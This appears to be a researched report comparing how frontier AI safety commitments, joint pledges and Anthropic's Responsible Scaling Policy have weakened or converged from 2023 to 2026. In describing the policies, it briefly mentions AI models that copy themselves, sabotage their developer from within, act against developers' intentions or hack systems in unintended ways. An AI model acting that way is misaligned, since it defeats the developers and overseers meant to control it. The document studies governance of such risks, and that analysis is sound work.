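# How AI safety commitments weaken and converge: companies, governments and standards bodies, 2023–2026

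## What counts as a safety commitment, and how to tell whether it has weakened

AI safety commitments are public promises about how developers will test the most capable AI models for severe dangers, and what they will do if they find one. The dangers are mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that automate AI research. Many of these promises appear in a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit these risks. The first framework dates from September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and originally proposed such policies.

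Most of the texts have changed since they first appeared. In July 2026 evaluators for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That charge is hard to check because one revision can tighten some clauses and loosen others, and loosening a clause sometimes fixes a bad rule.

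### Four kinds of text

A company writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. Some companies have internal checks on changes. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, for example, the board had to approve changes after consulting a separate trust. For the first two years, the usual consequence of breaching a framework was embarrassment. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

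Joint pledges are statements that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation, as at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. A signatory can't change the wording alone, but it can ignore the pledge, and nobody has the power to punish it for doing so. Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so when Stelling and colleagues counted. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, groups joint pledges with company frameworks and rates the group as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two. It rates the EU's AI Act as failing on none.

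Committees of experts at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards and revise them by their own procedures. A company that ignores a standard normally breaks no law, though it may lose a certificate or a customer. Standards matter more when legislation relies on them. For example, once the EU has cited a European technical standard as a harmonised standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Many standards cover management systems, which means they prescribe an organisation's procedures but not how safe its product must be.

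A law is the only one of the four that a developer cannot decline. Legislatures write and amend laws, and regulators or courts deal with breaches. The details may be in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet a legal duty. Under the EU's code for general-purpose AI, signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California's SB 53 gives a large developer thirty days after materially modifying its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The law penalizes a company for breaking its own rules but gives it considerable freedom to rewrite them if it does so publicly.

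### How an if-then commitment works

The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise, or if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), with a worked example about weapons of mass destruction.

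It starts from a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no specialist experience.

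Someone then has to test whether the model has reached the threshold. A direct test would have people attempt the dangerous task itself, so researchers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, and compare those who have the model with those who do not. This is slow and expensive, so the most common evaluation is a set of written questions that is deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold. Passing them doesn't establish that it is close, but a cautious developer acts at that point, which leaves a buffer.

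The safeguards in the example must reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice out of the model and make a terrorist group highly unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If the developer cannot achieve both, it should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice means halting development once warning signs appear. A promise to do this is a pause commitment. METR surveyed the twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

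A company can weaken any part of a commitment by raising the threshold, accepting a weaker test, describing the safeguard more vaguely or making the final decision optional. Karnofsky himself proposed an escape clause for when a rival outside the system is about to overtake, and such clauses now take several forms. A changed text does not prove bad faith, since he did not expect the first versions to last. He called the work "experimenting and prototyping", thought that many evaluations could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and doubted that voluntary promises alone would stop companies from racing.

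### Seven questions for two versions of a clause

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of company frameworks. It treated a change as material if it altered the scope, the trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, the extent of disclosure or the consequence. Slightly rearranged, and with exceptions listed separately, these criteria give seven questions a reader can ask when comparing any two clauses.

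The verb needs particular care because it affects how strong a commitment is. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and the plain present ("we test every model") highest, "aim to" and "intend to" lower, and "may" and "consider" lower still. Connecting words also matter. A list after "including" sets what the clause covers, so dropping an item changes the commitment, whereas a list after "for example" only illustrates it.

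Here is an invented pair, from no actual company.

> **Earlier version (invented).** We will test every model before release. If a model scores above 60 per cent on our written examination in biology and chemistry, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has confirmed that our safeguards stop it from helping with weapons. The board's safety committee decides whether we have met this condition.

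> **Later version (invented).** We will test each flagship model before release. If novices with the model complete weapons-related biology tasks at twice the rate of novices without it, we may delay release while we put appropriate safeguards in place, with outside review where useful. The chief executive decides, and may consider whether comparable models are already on sale. We will publish a summary of each test within thirty days.

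| Question | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | Over 60 per cent on a written examination | Double the success rate in a laboratory trial | Harder to trigger, perhaps a better measure |
| What must the company do? | Hold the model until safeguards stop the help | Delay while it adds "appropriate" safeguards | Looser: no standard to meet |
| Which models and risks? | Every model; biology and chemistry | Flagship models; biology | Narrower on both |
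| "Will" or "may"? | "Will not release" | "May delay" | Looser |
| Who decides? | A board committee | The chief executive | Less independent |
| Who checks? | An outside laboratory must confirm | Outside review "where useful"; a public summary | Weaker check, more disclosure |
| What exceptions? | None | Comparable models on sale | New exception |

Suppose a flagship model scores 70 per cent on the examination and makes novices one and a half times as successful in the laboratory. The earlier clause blocks its release until the outside laboratory is satisfied, while the later clause does not apply to it. The later clause would apply to a more dangerous model that tripled the novices' success, but it would still let the company choose whether to delay release. The later version never obliges the company to hold back a model, so the new exception is, strictly speaking, unnecessary.

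This is also why a tally of the table would mislead. The change from "will not" to "may" outweighs everything else in it, including the new duty to publish, which is a real improvement. Zhu gives every material change the same weight, and records a clause that is stronger in some respects and weaker in others as weakened, with a flag. That rule is workable for counting hundreds of clauses, but for a single important clause it is better to record both changes.

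Different readers can apply such questions and get the same answers to some extent. Zhu had two further language models code a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they matched his codes at 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and at 0.92 on what had become of the commitment. Agreement was much lower, at about 0.6, on whether the company's own account had announced the change. No human other than Zhu coded the clauses, so the agreement is evidence that the rules are clear but little evidence that they pick out what matters.

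### Dilution and its neighbours

Dilution is a change that makes a commitment require less, apply less often or become harder to check. Motive is not part of the definition, so the invented revision is dilution even if everyone who worked on it meant well.

A justified correction replaces a rule that has worked badly with one that serves the same purpose better. The switch from examination to laboratory trial might qualify, because a model can pass a written test from memory and still be of little use in a laboratory. But the switch also removes the buffer that the easier test provided. A company could make the change more credible by publishing results from both tests or by keeping the examination as a first screen. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a changelog and reasons, and that this matters most when the change comes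 close to a major release.

Two smaller cases in Zhu's collection show the distinction in practice. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. Since February 2026 it has promised to do so at least every twelve months, and its changelog gives the reason as alignment with "regulatory obligations". Nothing in that explanation suggests that two discussions a year had done any harm, so this looks like a minor dilution. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It replaced this with criteria for context, use and impact. There is a decent argument for the change, since a sixfold rise in performance is a crude sign of danger. But the change also removed the quarterly schedule, which outsiders could have held Naver to.

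In a breach, unlike dilution, the commitment's wording stays the same but conduct falls short of it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Because the commitment still stands, critics of a breach can cite its current text instead of relying on an old version, as they must after dilution.

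Weakening is hardest to see from outside when a company reinterprets a commitment without changing its text. Under the earlier invented clause, the company might decide that a preview for five hundred paying customers is not a "release", and comparing versions would not reveal the change. Vague terms make this easy, and the frameworks have many of them. Stelling and colleagues graded how verifiably the companies define the risk they will accept, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent. The definitions rely heavily on words like "severe" and "acceptable".

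Before reaching any of these verdicts, an assessor should check whether the company has replaced the file at the same web address or under the same version label. Zhu found nine files replaced this way, two of them with material changes. The assessor should also check whether a clause missing from a framework has moved to a companion document, perhaps in weaker form.

### Words and practice

Different pressures shape what a company publishes and what it does. A detailed promise creates legal exposure, especially now that California can fine a company for breaking it, so cautious lawyers have a reason to promise less than the engineers already do. But a company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold can promise a great deal without having to do much. Stelling and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why the best text on 24 of their 65 criteria came from outside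 the five leading developers.

A company can act more cautiously after weakening its stated commitments, as Anthropic did in late 2026. It had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he described the delay as a step to a higher standard and said no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI told British MPs that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A company that delays a model voluntarily is not obliged to do so again.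 These are also the companies' own accounts, and both have an interest in looking careful.

Rankings differ depending on whether they grade only a company's safety framework or also its conduct. Stelling and colleagues grade only the frameworks and put Meta (21 per cent) slightly above Google DeepMind (20 per cent). AI Lab Watch also considers other evidence, such as safety research and model reports, and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is similarly broad, with 37 indicators of responsible conduct, so a company's grade there can fall even if its framework has not changed.

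### Convergence

Convergence means that separate commitments become more alike, either in form, by adopting the same headings and procedures, or in substance, by requiring the same thing of the same model. The twelve frameworks that METR compared are largely similar in form. All of them describe safeguards for deployment, some kind of accountability and a way of updating the policy; eleven cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds. SB 53 and the EU's code encourage further convergence in form, because both call for a framework with thresholds.

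Companies also set their thresholds differently. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Meta's threshold, in the version METR examined, required that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that helps novices a lot, but no more than a product already on the market, would cross OpenAI's threshold and could well stay under Meta's. Meta's threshold depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models, rather than on total risk.

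Commitments can also converge on a stricter or a looser level. Companies have ample room to become stricter. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 51 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the actual leader, Anthropic, and a median of 18 per cent. A legal minimum can raise some companies' commitments while lowering others', depending on where each company started. The EU code's twelve-month review is stricter for a company that had no fixed schedule, but looser for Microsoft, which moved to that interval from six months.

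## Joint pledges from the White House to Seoul and after

Company frameworks look alike partly because all twelve companies in METR's comparison signed the same pledge, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That pledge built on promises that AI companies had begun making at the White House in July 2023, and two more joint texts followed in the autumn of 2026. The wording of these texts only partly supports the view that each requires less than the one before.

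### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledge, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The first is to "red-team" new models, which means deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses. Staff and outside experts would test whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control physical systems or copy itself.

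The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights against thieves and insiders, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on each significant new model. The other three commitments are to watermark AI-generated audio and images or mark their origin in a similar way, research societal risks such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

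The pledge took effect at once and was to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. It created no body to check compliance and left open what a company should do if its tests went badly. The preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the eight commitments makes this a condition of release. Under the pledge, a company could find that its model helped people make weapons, report the finding and release the model anyway.

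The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could therefore release a new one outside the pledge, as long as it was less powerful than the leading models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. This first revision in the series tightened the pledge by extending it to every signatory's next flagship model.

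### Whether companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the promises with what the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. The commitment on weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two authors separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

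The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent, while the September group averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the pledge better. If they are right, the scores partly measure what companies would have done without the pledge.

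Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every risk the pledge names, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent for watermarking, is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received those points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent.

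A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on model reports clearly required companies to publish what they were doing, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. The scoring was also lenient in giving Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

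For an earlier check, published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, Heikkilä relied on replies from six of the first seven signatories. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues largely agree, and they recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require a progress report, for instance six months after signing.

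### Seoul's promise not to develop or deploy

The Seoul pledge dealt with the question the White House text had left open. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

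That is the strongest promise in any of these joint texts. It covers development as well as release and makes no exception for what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The company can define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people will use the model. It also judges whether the remaining risk is low enough.

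Two companies can both keep the pledge while treating identical models differently. Suppose each company builds a model that can help a biology student make a known pathogen. A company that has set its threshold at substantial help to a novice must hold the model back until its safeguards work, while one that has set its threshold at help with starting a pandemic can release it immediately.

Another sentence, near the beginning of the text, allows the signatories' approaches to "evolve" if the companies publish their reasons. This matters because the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do. Read literally, the wording favours the companies, because it classes all eight numbered paragraphs as approaches that may evolve, including the one with the promise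 not to develop or deploy. Only the general aim of managing risks effectively stays fixed, so a signatory could withdraw the strongest promise in the text by explaining why. A critic can still argue that the Seoul pledge lets a company change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but not whether it does so.

The pledge also provided few ways to check compliance. Companies must be open about how they carry it out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. In those cases, they should share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A year later, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it often remained unclear whether companies were following their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance.

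### Who published a framework

Publication is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check, but the number of signatories that have published a framework depends on what qualifies as one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had published none, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. That matches METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks. The list omits IBM and Samsung, although the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison linked to a document from each. If those two documents count, only six signatories have no framework: the three Chinese companies, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

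xAI met the deadline only loosely. The version of its framework that METR linked to was a draft dated 20 February 2025, just after the Paris summit. Whoever missed the deadline seems to have felt little pressure to catch up, because the total stood at twelve in May 2025 and was still twelve in December. By June 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the Future of Life Institute was urging Mistral to publish a full one.

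### Twelve frameworks under the same headings

The central promise of the Seoul pledge covers both deployment and development, but only six of the twelve published frameworks that METR compared contain conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere has neither. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, but this alone does not break the pledge, which allowed other kinds of thresholds.

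Seven of the twelve companies commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing, but Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia do not. This omission can undermine a strict threshold, because a company that tests with poor instructions or without useful tools may conclude that a model is safe when a determined user could get much more out of it.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon list models that automate AI research, but Meta and G42 do not. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code, which are more familiar harms. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions.

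Even where the danger is the same, companies describe it differently. These are some of the thresholds that METR collected for biological weapons, in several cases as part of a wider category:

| Framework | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
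| Microsoft, "High" | Someone with a scientific education, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one in the expert's case |
| Magic | A non-expert, or an expert | Make a viable pandemic agent, or a novel threat in the expert's case |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

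If a model significantly helped a science graduate make and use a known biological agent that does not spread between people, it would cross Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds but not Magic's, which for a non-expert requires an agent capable of causing a pandemic. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on an estimate of how much extra harm the model could be expected to cause. Yet all five companies can truthfully report that they have a threshold for biological weapons.

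### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after industry leaders had suggested slowing development, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its main provisions, quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, set out four layers of control.

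Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. They report to an independent committee of the board, which ensures that someone fixes the problems they find.

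The auditor and the board committee are real additions. In 2023 the companies promised outside red-teaming, in which experts attack a model. An auditor instead checks whether the company's own monitoring would catch a problem, including during training. Under the Seoul pledge, companies were to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers have so far been the main judges of their own models.

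The board committee addresses a weakness that the Future of Life Institute had identified in July. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives, and OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisory group. An independent committee that receives its own reports from the auditor would at least know when executives had ignored a warning. The provisions make the committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, but they do not expressly give it the power to stop a release.

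Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, describes the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves governance questions unanswered.

The objection to the Accord is that nobody can enforce it. It is not a law, and Trump himself called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It names no common auditor and no testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but until they have agreed, a company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow brief and still claim to comply. The Accord also uses words such as "robust" without specifying how good the controls must be.

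There are two indirect routes to enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a claim. And if a company wrote the audit into its safety framework, California could in principle fine it for skipping the audit. Both routes work better against a company that skips the audit than against one that commissions a bad one, but a bad audit seems more likely.

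### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Six weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that signed both this declaration and the earlier text that autumn. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although the declaration remains open to them.

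The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to disclosing what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they know of. Developers will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. The shutdown commitment is new, and useful because companies run many models that the public never sees. However, the declaration does not commit developers to shutting down a model in any stated circumstances.

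Its most demanding sentence commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on the country, and a company has nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised standards for the most capable models. The wording on incident reporting is softer still, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

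### Whether later pledges require less

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 in the end | 20 in the end | 6 | 9 |
| When to stop | No condition | When safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | No condition reported | No condition, but a means of shutdown |
| Outside scrutiny | Red-teaming of major releases | Red-teaming; other evaluations "as appropriate" | Auditor or evaluator of the company's controls | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
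| Oversight inside the company | Programme against insider threats | Assigned roles and resources | Checking team and independent board committee | Work towards a clear structure with independent oversight |
| Publication | Report on each significant release | Framework and how the company applies it | No duty reported | Capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Protection of weights | Detailed duty | Shorter duty | No duty reported | No duty |
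| Deadline | Immediate | February 2025, for the framework | None reported | None |

Between 2023 and 2024 the pledges became more demanding. The Seoul text added thresholds, a condition for stopping, a deadline and a duty to explain changes. It also reaffirmed nearly everything on the White House list, though in one long sentence that dropped most of the detail.

The 2026 texts are weaker on the point that matters most for severe risks, because neither says when a company must hold a model back. The Accord is stronger on who checks the company's work, but that does not make up for this gap. An auditor can establish whether a company's controls work as intended, but cannot find that the company should have stopped if it never promised to stop at a particular level of danger.

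However, the newer texts do not replace the older ones. All six companies in the Accord also signed the Seoul pledge, and Wang and colleagues note that the White House commitments survived when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. A company that signed all three still formally has the duties in each. An auditor under the Accord could therefore test a company against the thresholds it published after Seoul, if the company agreed to include them in the audit.

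The signatories' expectations about law have also changed. The 2023 text was described in its own wording as a first step, and it stated that managing the risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In the Accord, the companies and the president say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

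## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before companies in Seoul promised to write one, and has since replaced it eight times. The Responsible Scaling Policy began as a promise not to train or release models that the company could not make safe enough, but since February 2026 it has mainly been a promise to publish plans and explain risks. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in November, shows that the February revision was the largest but not the first to reduce the company's commitments.

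### Version 1.0

The first version sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic specified both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what much more capable models would need. It promised to have the tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below.

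Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a safety margin. If a model passed, one trained with up to six times as much "effective compute" should still be below the threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so develop them faster, and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act too, and that governments would be ready to help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

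Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to a rival's conduct only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and not because an ordinary competitor had weak safeguards.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it gave Anthropic more freedom to decide when the promise applied. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests it had specified in advance. The interval between full assessments grew from three months to six, and the sixfold margin became an informal estimate. For ASL-3, Anthropic replaced lists of required measures with descriptions of the result those measures should achieve.

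Some of these changes followed lapses. Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexibility. The three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval between tests. Anthropic's better reason is that the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods.

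This version also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, and a requirement that Anthropic write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, with comments from internal critics and outside experts.

Version 2.0 greatly widened the exception for rivals, which had previously covered an emergency involving a rogue state. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and was seriously endangering the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The change log lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but omits this one.

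Version 2.1 (March 2025) split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and clarified which thresholds required safeguards beyond ASL-3.

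In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for the next level ready in advance. It promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The change log records that the earlier promise was dropped, but the summary on Anthropic's policy page describes the updates as minor and mentions only the new promise.

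### The security change of May 2025

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 safeguards had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, employees working for a capable foreign government. An amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards, eight days after the revision took effect.

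Anthropic said ASL-3 did not need to cover such people. The biological threat it had in mind involved many users with access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak anyone could copy than from theft by one of a few employees. For AI R&D-4, it was worried about models sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

The argument has some merit, but an insider who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. The timing makes the change harder to accept as a correction. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would have needed protection against sophisticated insiders to meet ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It removed that requirement the week before it would first have applied, and did not state in the change log whether it could have met it. By the definition used for the other cases, this is dilution, but only of one clause,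 and Anthropic made the change alongside protections it had not applied to any earlier model.

### What version 3.0 removed or moved

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, and the central change was to the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 lists safeguards in two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

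The protections above ASL-3 mostly changed from commitments by Anthropic to recommendations for the whole industry. If a model can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create a weapon as destructive as COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and policy advice to governments on detecting such threats. It recommends that, at this threshold, the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal the weights or break the safeguards. That would probably require SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to have protections stronger than ASL-3 in place before deploying a model at the corresponding threshold.

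The rewritten policy dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under the old policy, if a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

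The new policy keeps something like the affirmative case. Anthropic recommends that any developer relying heavily on AI systems make a strong argument that those systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. It promises only to describe the systems, its monitoring and the risk. The policy keeps only the higher research threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it "may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds with lighter requirements.

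| Version | When Anthropic may go ahead without the safeguards it considers necessary | What it must do in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival has reached or is about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and seek regulation |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | By default, for safeguards that are only industry recommendations | Report the risk and justify the decision |

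Before version 3, rivals' conduct could be a reason to release Anthropic from a duty to delay. Under version 3, in two situations described in an appendix, whether Anthropic has that duty in the first place depends on its rivals' conduct.

In the first case, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the remaining research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This requirement ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

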